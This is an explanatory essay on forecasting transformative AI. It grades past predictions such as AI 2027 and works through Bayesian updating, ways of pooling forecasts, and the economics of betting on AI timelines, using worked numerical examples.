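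Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to when people expected AGI. Those who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Its example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. He and Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, disagree mainly about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, which no benchmark result can settle.

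### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario with dates can be graded by its pace. If a scenario predicts a result after four months and the result takes five, the world is moving at 80% of the predicted pace. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) applied this method to the project's own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

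The predictions varied in accuracy. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its market value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The AI Futures Project also graded itself harshly on its prediction of how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that the group had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. The speed-up had grown about as steeply as predicted, but from a lower starting point.

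The overall figure of 65% gives each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting the 15 predictions equally instead raises the median pace to 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on track.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August 2026 events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the improvement may come from the group dropping some old predictions, including the ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores that had gone badly. The update lists two clear failures: a survey of how much the public worries about AI had not moved as predicted, and China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

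Outsiders disagree about the scenario's record too. In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the scenario's August predictions had come true about a month late. Commenters replied that a month is a lot for a forecast made only four or five months ahead, and put the delay at 20% to 33%. One also noticed that the post had compared a prediction about one version of the OSWorld test with scores on another.

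These disputes matter less than they seem to over a five-year window. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so an event it predicted for January 2027 was 21 months away. At 90% of the predicted pace, that event would happen in March 2027, and at 65%, in December 2027.

The more serious objection is that the predictions graded so far were the easy ones. Several readers noted that even sceptics expected much the same progress in 2025 and 2026. The scenario breaks with ordinary trends in 2027, when AI takes over AI research. A commenter on Second Thoughts argued that steady progress until then doesn't imply a sudden leap afterwards. The good grades therefore support the group's reading of current trends much more strongly than its account of the leap.

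### Forecasts that came too early

Some well-known predictions have failed in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that uses AI models to cross-check its verdicts, had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would do better.
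- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance.

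The website picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of anyone's accuracy. Hinton's claim was about AI's capability, but the website grades it by the effect on the number of radiologists, which grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Comparing AI and radiologists on the same scans would test the claim itself. Even so, anyone who had planned a career around Hinton's advice would have made a serious mistake. Amodei's prediction looks more premature than wrong, since by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code. That fits Todd's finding that company leaders' predictions tend to be months too early.

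The annual State of AI Report (2026) publishes about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them itself a year later. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The latest ten were its worst set so far by full hits, with two hits, five partly right and three misses. The report says readers should be suspicious of the partial results.

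Many of the events it wrongly predicted did happen, but later. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an open part of the US–China trade war within a year, which took until about 2022. With half credit for partly right answers, it scored highest on what AI companies would do, at 75%, and lowest on geopolitics and investment, at 38%. These rates can't show whether it is well calibrated, because it gives no probabilities. How good a rate is depends on how likely the events were, so being right half the time is excellent for events with a one-in-ten chance but poor for events that were likely anyway.

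Economic forecasts have a mixed record. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. This is weak evidence of skill, since anyone who assumed that each year would resemble the last would have done as well. Forecasters underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted a rate of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

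### How much a poor record should move a forecast

Counting misses that share a cause as separate evidence greatly overstates the case for correcting a forecast. If the outcomes of the tournament's four AI questions were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the specialists over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. But the rapid improvement of large language models lay behind all four results, and if the four count as a single observation, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1. The same problem applies to the calibration table. One hundred forecasts about AI benchmarks could all be too low for one reason, and a result that looks like a 1-in-50 fluke would then be quite ordinary.

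Accuracy on benchmarks does not guarantee accuracy about the economy either. Cotra came third out of 421 in AI Digest's survey. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks but "completely bombed" the revenue question, forecasting about $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The error was partly due to the survey's starting figure, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

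The size of any correction is a matter of judgement. To illustrate, we can assume a constant hazard rate and a group whose median date for AGI is 18 years away, as the AI researchers' was in December 2024.

| How much faster AGI comes than the group expects | Corrected median | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18 years | 18% |
| 1.25 times | 14.4 years | 21% |
| 2 times | 9 years | 32% |
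| 5 times | 3.6 years | 62% |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too slow by about a factor of five, since AI made in 13 months most of the progress that Todd had expected to take more than five years. Applying that factor to AGI would mean assuming that AI will overcome the remaining obstacles as quickly as it learned to solve exam-style mathematics problems. A factor between 1.25 and 2 seems easier to defend, because it allows for a real tendency to underestimate AI without assuming that every ability will improve as quickly as performance on the fastest-moving benchmark.

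Some forecasters have also already corrected their own mistakes, so anyone who adjusts the forecasts again for the same mistakes will overshoot. Todd had fixed both mistakes described earlier by the end of 2025 and made better forecasts from then on. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether AI researchers' shorter timelines reflect real learning or the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The latest survey's estimate of 18 years fits that habit, though the 2016 survey's 45 years does not.

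Forecasters who know that past forecasts were too low still can't be sure how much to raise new ones. After underestimating revenue for 2025, Cotra forecast $110 billion for December 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly reached that figure by July. Todd forecast $225 billion for the end of 2026 but now suspects that was too high.

A single surprise may also require no correction. In the same post, Cotra listed five things that AI probably wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026 and expected to be right about roughly four. One was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI has since done that, but she had expected about one miss.

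### Whether to trust superforecasters

The main argument for trusting superforecasters is their record on ordinary questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists easily beat educated members of the public, and taking the median of many people's answers improved the forecasts further.

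However, superforecasters' usual approach may be a weakness on AI. They tend to start from how often things have happened before and adjust cautiously. This works well for wars, elections and treaties, where the dramatic outcome usually doesn't occur, but badly for a quantity that doubles every few months. In the tournament, individual superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had some advantage, because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. But even the combined forecasts didn't beat extending the trend, so that method can give a reasonable estimate of next year's benchmark scores.

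It is harder to tell whether success over a few months carries over to five years or more. In the tournament, which is the best evidence so far, people's accuracy on short-term questions showed no connection to their views about long-term risks. The accurate forecasters' scores therefore give little reason to prefer their long-run views to anyone else's, though this doesn't show that those views are wrong.

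The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. That September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time. The result went against the expectations of the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) withdrew his year-old view that AI wasn't close to the best human forecasters.

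Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replies that superforecasters still lead on the overall table, and that most of the questions settled so far were short-term ones with plenty of data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about the kinds of questions settled applies equally to its own forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats it as unknown how much AI systems' skill declines on less familiar kinds of question. About a year earlier, the systems then available did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

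Superforecasters deserve considerable weight on whether governments will restrict AI, whether a war will interrupt chip supplies and how quickly institutions will change their rules, because these resemble the questions on which they have done well. Measured trends and people who work with the newest models have been more reliable on AI capabilities. A forecaster can therefore use those sources to predict what AI will be able to do in 2028, and ask superforecasters for the chance of a slowdown or a long diffusion gap.

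## Combining the evidence and revising the number

The evidence consists of a base rate of a few percent, a trend that could reach work-year tasks before 2031, a disputed measurement of how much AI speeds up research, and surveys that imply probabilities from almost zero to 38%. To combine these into one probability, a forecaster can split the future into cases and forecast each one, or average other people's final numbers.

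### Splitting the future into cases

The cases must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible future. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Probability of the case | Chance of transformative AI by the end of 2031 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research automation feeds on itself | 35% | 70% | 24.50% |
| Trends continue without that feedback | 35% | 25% | 8.75% |
| Progress stalls | 15% | 3% | 0.45% |
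| Governments or companies deliberately slow development | 15% | 10% | 1.50% |
| Total | 100% | | 35.20% |

A deliberate slowdown is most likely after AI has begun to automate research and has frightened people, so many futures would fit both the first row and the last. Any future with a substantial deliberate slowdown before the deadline goes in the last row, whatever happened first. A war that cuts off the supply of chips counts as stalled progress.

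The chance in the first row is below 100% because the feedback might not start until 2030, or might produce AI that is excellent at research but has barely affected the rest of the economy by the deadline. Someone whose definition of transformative AI requires a tenfold acceleration in economic growth might replace the four chances with 20%, 3%, 0% and 2%, which would make the total about 8%.

Forecasters can find out which inputs matter by changing one at a time over a range that seems plausible. When they change the probability of one case, they scale the other three in proportion so that all four still add up to 100%.

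| Input | Total at the low value | Total at the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that research automation feeds on itself (20% to 50%) | 27% | 43% |
| Chance of transformative AI if it does (40% to 90%) | 25% | 42% |
| Chance if trends continue without feedback (10% to 40%) | 30% | 40% |
| Probability of a deliberate slowdown (5% to 30%) | 38% | 31% |
| Chance if there is a slowdown (2% to 25%) | 34% | 37% |
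| Chance if progress stalls (0% to 10%) | 35% | 36% |

The total is most sensitive to the chance of transformative AI in the feedback case, and almost as sensitive to the probability of that case. It is 21% with both set low and 53% with both set high. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it studying whether research automation can sustain itself and what would follow if it did.

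Dropping the slowdown row and rescaling the rest gives just under 40%. That is the figure to compare with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, because in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues made those forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some of them had been assuming this and others hadn't thought much about it.

### Averaging several sources

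Suppose four sources give 5%, 20%, 50% and 70%. Their plain average is 36%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the four sources' odds are 0.053, 0.25, 1 and 2.33. Multiply them and take the fourth root:

pooled odds = (0.053 × 0.25 × 1 × 2.33)^(1/4) ≈ 0.42

Converting back gives 0.42/1.42, or about 30%.

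As with survey answers, the plain average suits someone who thinks only one source is worth listening to but can't tell which. It gives each of the four a 25% probability of being that source. The geometric mean of the odds suits someone who thinks all four are competent and have weighed partly different evidence. Evidence multiplies odds, so it makes sense to combine them with an average that also works by multiplication.

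The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose all four sources learn of evidence that is three times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2031 as if it won't. The geometric mean rises to 56% whether the sources revise their numbers before the reader pools them or the reader revises the pooled number afterwards. The plain average gives 55% in the first case and 63% in the second. These two results would agree if the reader also gave more weight to the sources that had considered the evidence more likely, but people who average forecasts seldom do this.

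However, one extreme answer can distort a geometric mean. If the lowest estimate were 0.1% instead of 5%, the geometric mean would fall from 30% to 13%, while the plain average would fall only from 36% to 35%. A single answer of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero. The plain average seems the better choice here because forecasts of transformative AI differ largely through disagreement about how the world works, even among people who have seen the same data.

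### When sources share their evidence

Suppose two forecasters both start at 5% and, after looking at the evidence, both arrive at 20%. Each has raised the odds from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75. If they looked at entirely separate evidence, a reader who also starts at 5% and trusts both should apply the factor twice, which gives 54%. If they read the same report, the reader should apply it only once, which gives 20%.

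Many forecasts of early arrival are closer to the second situation. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out that well-known charts of a coming take-off often use METR's time horizons and the same set of data. If the 50% and 70% sources both rely on METR's work, a cautious reader could merge them into one source at 60%. That leaves three numbers, with a plain average of 28% and a geometric mean of 21%.

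The low numbers may share evidence too, though people are often tempted to look for shared evidence only among sources they disagree with. If the 5% and 20% both come from surveys that closed before November 2026, merging only those two raises the plain average to 44%. Merging both pairs brings it back to 36%.

Methods can agree for the same reason. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues used three methods to estimate when AI would fully automate coding, based on time horizons, the speed-up AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. They combined the results in a weighted mixture, an average with unequal weights. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave "basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident.

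But the three methods differed only in how they estimated the capability needed for full automation. The rest of the model was the same, and one person had guessed the inputs. The forecasters acknowledge in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. Less than three months later, METR published an estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic that was unexpected given the whole model. Agreement between the methods couldn't have revealed a mistake in the parts they shared.

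Forecasters also share evidence by talking to one another. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast and that full automation of coding corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. Kokotajlo also estimated that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 at that rate takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys had implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would have put it in November 2027. Kokotajlo chose the longer doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, so averaging all three forecasters' dates counts some of Lifland's and Greenblatt's caution twice.

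### Deferring to people with private information

Some AI company researchers have long expected AI to automate their work sooner than outside forecasters predict. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives these predictions limited weight because many other researchers expect automation later. It still counts them as some evidence, because if nobody at the companies had expected automated coding by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then.

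This argument has the awkward consequence that hearing an insider predict early automation should change a forecast only slightly, because somebody at the companies will nearly always be optimistic. Suppose there is a 99% chance that some respected insiders predict early automation if it is near, and an 80% chance if it isn't. A forecaster's estimate that starts at 20% should then rise only to 24% if such a prediction is made, but fall to about 1% if none is.

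It helps to separate whether a private claim is true from what would follow if it were, so that a reader can disagree with one step without rejecting the whole argument. A Redwood Research author doubted that AI was speeding up Anthropic's labour fourfold, but said that being convinced of it would move their median for automated coding from four years away to about 1.3 years. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly works out what would have to happen first for Anthropic's forecast to be on track, and concludes that the forecast is unlikely to come true.

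Doubt about a claim should reduce its effect on the forecast. Suppose a company's internal results, if honestly reported, have a 60% chance of looking impressive if transformative AI is coming by 2031, and a 20% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 3. But suppose there is also a 40% chance that the company's reports are uninformative, meaning that they would sound impressive 60% of the time in either case. The overall chances of an impressive report are then 60% and 36%, so the ratio drops to 1.67. After an impressive report, a forecaster who started at 20% should move to 29%, instead of the 43% that a fully trusted report would justify.

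Evidence from outside inspectors should also be discounted, but by less. METR depends on Anthropic to give it access. Mother Jones reports that one person who co-wrote METR's assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and that METR's updated policy would now require recusal. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

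Private information doesn't all point the same way, either. OpenAI's index shows only a small rise in the company's pace of progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the company's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. They also thought they were still better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, although one doubted that this would last. Forecasters therefore can't settle on a number just by trusting insiders.

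### Leaving room for a wrong model

A probability produced by a model assumes that the model is right. In August 2026 the AI Futures Model, with Brendan Halstead's inputs, gave a 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. One way to reproduce the lower figures is to give the model 80% of the weight and give the other 20% to a slower forecast, with a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035.

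People usually allow for unknown problems by moving their dates later. In April 2025, Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he chose a median of 2030 to allow for such problems. In August 2026 he was still glad he had made the adjustment. By November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027. If that forecast is right, he should have moved the model's date earlier rather than later.

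Unknown factors can also speed things up, and Lifland allowed for this at later stages. In January 2026, his median for automated coding was about 1.5 years later than the model's, but his median for TED-AI was 1.5 years earlier because the model left out AI's contribution to chip production and the wider economy.

The same applies to the 35% from the table of cases. Giving 20% of the weight to the possibility that the whole framework is wrong lowers the total to 29% if the fallback is a 5% base rate and raises it to 38% if the fallback is 50%, so the forecaster has to justify the choice of fallback.

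### Bayes' rule

Once there is a number, new evidence should change it according to Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the event is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes the odds to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or 43%. The same evidence would raise a probability of 5% to 14%, or one of 50% to 75%.

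Two people can see the same result and correctly revise their probabilities in opposite directions, because transformative AI could arrive by 2031 under several different rates of progress. Suppose the chance that it arrives by then is 80% if progress is fast, 40% if it is medium and 10% if it is slow. A new measurement then falls in the middle of the range, a result that had a 20% chance of occurring if progress is fast, 50% if it is medium and 5% if it is slow.

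| | Beliefs before (fast, medium, slow) | Chance by 2031, before | Chance by 2031, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50%, 40%, 10% | 57% | 53% |
| Forecaster B | 5%, 25%, 70% | 21% | 36% |

Forecaster A expected fast progress and becomes less confident of it, while Forecaster B mostly expected slow progress and has to give up that view. Whether a result is "good news for short timelines" therefore depends on what the listener expected beforehand.

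### Why nobody can plan to change their mind

A coherent forecaster can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their probability on average. Anyone who expects next month's news to raise it on average should raise it today. Suppose the 20% forecaster from before is looking for a piece of evidence that has a 60% chance of appearing if the event is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance that it appears is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28%. If it appears, the forecaster goes to 43%, and if it doesn't, to 11%. Weighted by how likely each is, the two new probabilities average 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%, which is 20% again.

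The rule applies only to the average move, so a forecaster can properly expect many small moves in one direction and a rare large move in the other. In this example, the probability falls 72% of the time.

The rule also applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, not to the median date. If the hazard rate is constant, the median is always the same number of years away, so each year without the event moves the median date one year later, even if the forecaster made no mistake.

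### Two forecasters' medians, 2018 to 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have an unusually long record of revisions. The AI Futures Project has collected their median dates for AGI, which it defines as TED-AI. The oldest entries are rough. The first, for instance, is inferred from a 30% chance that Kokotajlo gave to a similar event by 2040. The April 2026 dates are the January dates adjusted by the reported shift of about a year and a half.

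| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2020 | 2050, then 2030 in November | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
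| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland based his forecasts partly on new facts. In 2022 he moved his date earlier because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. Some of his other reasons were less clearly evidence about AI. His late date in 2021 reflected his general belief that people who work on AI safety lean towards short timelines. In mid-2024 he moved from 2038 to 2035, as far as he remembers, at least partly because he was spending time around people who expected AGI sooner.

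Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him. *AI 2027* kept its original date because, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, changing the timeline of a finished story would have taken a lot of work.

During 2025, both men then moved their forecasts to later dates. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model, among other things. Kokotajlo thought that events were running somewhat behind the scenario. The nine months between April 2025 and January 2026 can explain only a small part of these delays. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

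In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again, after new models kept to the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, the second change alone makes the date about six months earlier. The August update moved the dates only slightly.

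In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, which bore directly on the assumption that had pushed the model's dates later a year before. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all expected SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028.

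The most aggressive version of the model had given less than 4% to a pace that high, but an unlikely result is evidence only to the extent that it was more likely in one kind of future than in another. Suppose a forecaster gave SAR a 20% chance by the end of 2027, and thought that such a pace had a 12% chance of appearing by November 2026 if SAR was coming that soon and a 2% chance if it wasn't. The overall chance of the result was then 4%. Seeing it raises the forecaster's estimate from 20% to 60%. A rise that large is coherent if not seeing the result would have lowered the estimate slightly, in this case to about 18%.

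The model's 4% also affects how far to believe METR. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to report such a pace if it was real as if it wasn't. Someone who fully trusted the model would then put the probability that the pace was real at only 29%. To reach 80%, they would need METR's report to be 96 times as likely if the pace was real as if it wasn't. The large revisions in November therefore make sense for a forecaster who already doubted the model or strongly trusted METR, but less sense for one who took the 4% at face value.

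### Whether the evidence was there before

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November revisions but thought many of them were months late, and he asked what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace of development, and their employees had been saying loudly that timelines were short. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5-fold.

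Suppose a forecaster would give SAR by the end of 2027 a 60% chance if METR found a doubled pace, and 10% if it didn't. A forecast of 20% before the report is coherent only if the forecaster thought METR had a 20% chance of finding a doubled pace. Someone who thought that chance was 50% should already have forecast 35%.

In the forecasters' defence, company statements and an outside assessment are different evidence even when they agree, because the companies might have made the same statements anyway. METR had already criticised Anthropic's staff surveys. In a statement in ETV Bharat, Anthropic's McCandlish accepts that outsiders struggle to get a strong sense of the rate of progress. Zvi himself grants that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change.

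Public data showed signs of acceleration, but their meaning was unclear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence that three of them had accelerated since 2023. Reasoning models seemed to be the cause. These findings are a reason to expect faster progress, but they are not evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development.

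Lifland's record gives Zvi's complaint some support. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median moved earlier five times in a row. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen about one time in 16, which suggests he may have been moving too little each time. But he and Kokotajlo moved their forecasts later for most of 2025, so a habit of reacting slowly to good results can't explain the whole record. Their recorded 4% also shows they didn't expect METR's result. They seem to have made their main mistake in August, when they relied too much on one model for research speed-ups, rather than in November, when they reacted to the surprise.

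Zvi also thinks that some people have now overcorrected, and that only part of the November shift was catching up. His own probability of SAR in 2027 is slightly below 50%. A forecaster who revised their estimate after METR's report should also have revised it after OpenAI's. If METR's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 3 and OpenAI's had 0.7, someone who started at 20% would rise to 43% and then fall to 34%.

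Writing down likelihoods in advance makes such disputes easier to settle. The next table starts from the 35% in the table of cases and again uses invented numbers.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | Chance if transformative AI is coming by 2031 | Chance if it isn't | New probability if it happens | New probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second company's pace of progress doubles, mainly because of AI | 60% | 30% | 52% | 24% |
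| Time horizons take more than seven months to double | 10% | 30% | 15% | 41% |
| SAR arrives | 40% | 3% | 88% | 25% |

These observations share causes, so a forecaster who sees two of them can't simply apply both ratios. The last row shows that if SAR hasn't arrived by January 2028, this forecaster should drop only from 35% to 25%. In *AI #194*, Zvi compares the credibility that early forecasters should lose in that case with what Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance, while others had put Clinton at 99%.

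## Comparing a credence with bets and market prices

Someone who announces a 50% chance of transformative AI risks nothing by saying so, so listeners often ask whether the speaker would bet on it. For most events, this is a good test. If you stake a to win b, you expect to break even when your credence is a/(a + b). Someone who willingly stakes $10 to win $90 on rain tomorrow must think rain is at least 10% likely, and whoever takes the other side must think it is at most 10% likely. The bet puts a limit on each person's credence, but neither credence has to be exactly 10%.

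Betting on rain tests a person's credence because a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not it rains. Transformative AI may change what a dollar is worth, so someone who expects it may accept only odds that imply a much lower probability than the one they hold.

### What a dollar is worth afterwards

Let v be the value of a dollar to the bettor once transformative AI arrives, as a fraction of its value otherwise. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich. On that assumption, v is 0.2 if AI makes the bettor five times as rich. If AI kills everyone, v is zero.

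Suppose a bettor with credence p stakes a to win b, and nobody pays until the deadline. The expected gain is p × v × b and the expected loss is (1 − p) × a. Setting them equal gives the odds at which the bet breaks even:

a/(a + b) = pv/(pv + 1 − p)

Someone with a credence of 50% and a v of 0.2 therefore bets like a person with a credence of 0.1/0.6, or 17%. They should refuse to stake $20 to win $80, although anyone with a credence of 50% would normally accept that bet. The table gives the apparent credence for other values.

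| Value of a dollar afterwards (v) | True credence 10% | True credence 50% | True credence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 67% | 89% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 17% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 5% | 17% |

The first row is there because money could also become more valuable. People who live on their wages would badly need savings if AI took their jobs. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which each household's share of automated labour depends on its wealth when the AI arrives. A dollar held then could be worth more than a dollar today.

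An observer who knows v can calculate someone's credence from the bets they will accept. If someone will bet at odds of up to 20% but no higher, their credence is 20% when v is 1, 33% when v is 0.5 and 56% when v is 0.2. But nobody knows v, and it differs between people. For example, v is low for a philanthropist who wants to pay for safety research before dangerous systems exist, because the winnings would arrive at the same time as the systems.

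### Delay, default and disputed results

A bet on the next five years may also tie up money for five years. At 5% interest, a dollar in five years is worth 78 cents today, so even a buyer certain of winning would pay at most 78 cents for a bet that pays out a dollar.

The winner may also fail to collect. A sceptic who loses could owe a large sum in the middle of an economic upheaval, or the two sides may disagree about whether the event has happened. If the 50% believer thinks there is an 80% chance of collecting after a win, the effective v falls from 0.2 to 0.16 and the apparent credence from 17% to 14%. If the believer must also hand over the stake at the start and earns no interest on it, a contract that pays $1 is worth 0.5 × 0.16 × 0.78, or about 6 cents.

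A bet's resolution rules can put either side at a disadvantage. Suppose two people use a Metaculus question to settle a bet. AI might be able to automate all work by 2027 but not meet the question's criteria until 2030, or Metaculus might close or reword the question. The person betting on AI wins only if AI arrives and neither problem occurs. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a bet with the opposite bias. DeBoer would win only if a long list of measures all still looked normal three years later. Each condition was lenient, such as US unemployment of no more than 18%, but deBoer would lose if any one failed, even if AI was not the cause.

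### Paying the believer first

The usual solution is to pay the believer in transformative AI up front. As Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the optimist pays the pessimist (here, the believer) in advance, and the pessimist pays back more if the world still exists at the deadline. No money changes hands after transformative AI arrives, so the believer doesn't have to guess what money would be worth then.

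Suppose the believer receives $1 now and repays R in five years if nothing has happened. At 5% interest, $1 grows to $1.276 in that time. The believer expects to repay with probability 1 − p, so the deal is worth taking if

R ≤ 1.276/(1 − p)

A believer who puts the probability at 50% can promise to repay up to about $2.55. A sceptic who puts it at 10% sees a 90% chance of collecting, so they need a repayment of at least $1.276/0.9, or about $1.42. Any repayment between these amounts suits both.

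Still, few people make such bets, partly because believers can take ordinary loans instead. If the believer can borrow from a bank at 8%, they repay $1.47 in five years for each $1 borrowed now, so they have no reason to promise the sceptic more than that. This narrows the range of acceptable terms from $1.42–$2.55 to $1.42–$1.47. At 6%, the believer would repay the bank only $1.34, which is less than the sceptic's minimum of $1.42, so no bet between them makes sense. Vasco Grilo, who has offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, replies that believers should take bank loans until another loan is no longer worthwhile, and then take the bet as well. That is correct, but the sceptic would then take on the risk of lending to someone who has already borrowed that much.

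The repair also moves the risk of default to the sceptic, who has to trust someone who expects to be dead or very rich by the repayment date. If the sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance of not being repaid, the minimum repayment rises from $1.42 to $1.77, which is more than the bank charges.

### Bets on the record

All the bets in this table are open as of December 2026. The last column shows the lowest credence at which the believer breaks even, assuming v is 1 and the winner is sure to collect.

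| Believer and sceptic | Stakes | Event | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | Caplan paid $100; Yudkowsky repays $200 plus inflation if he loses | AI outside human control ends the world before 2030 | 35%, at a real interest rate of 2% |
| Barnett and Caplan, 2023 | $500 against $2,000, in shares | World output rises 30% above its previous yearly peak in a single year by 2043 | 20% |
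| Karnofsky and Caplan | $1,000 against $5,000, plus inflation | World output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, by the end of 2044 | 17% |
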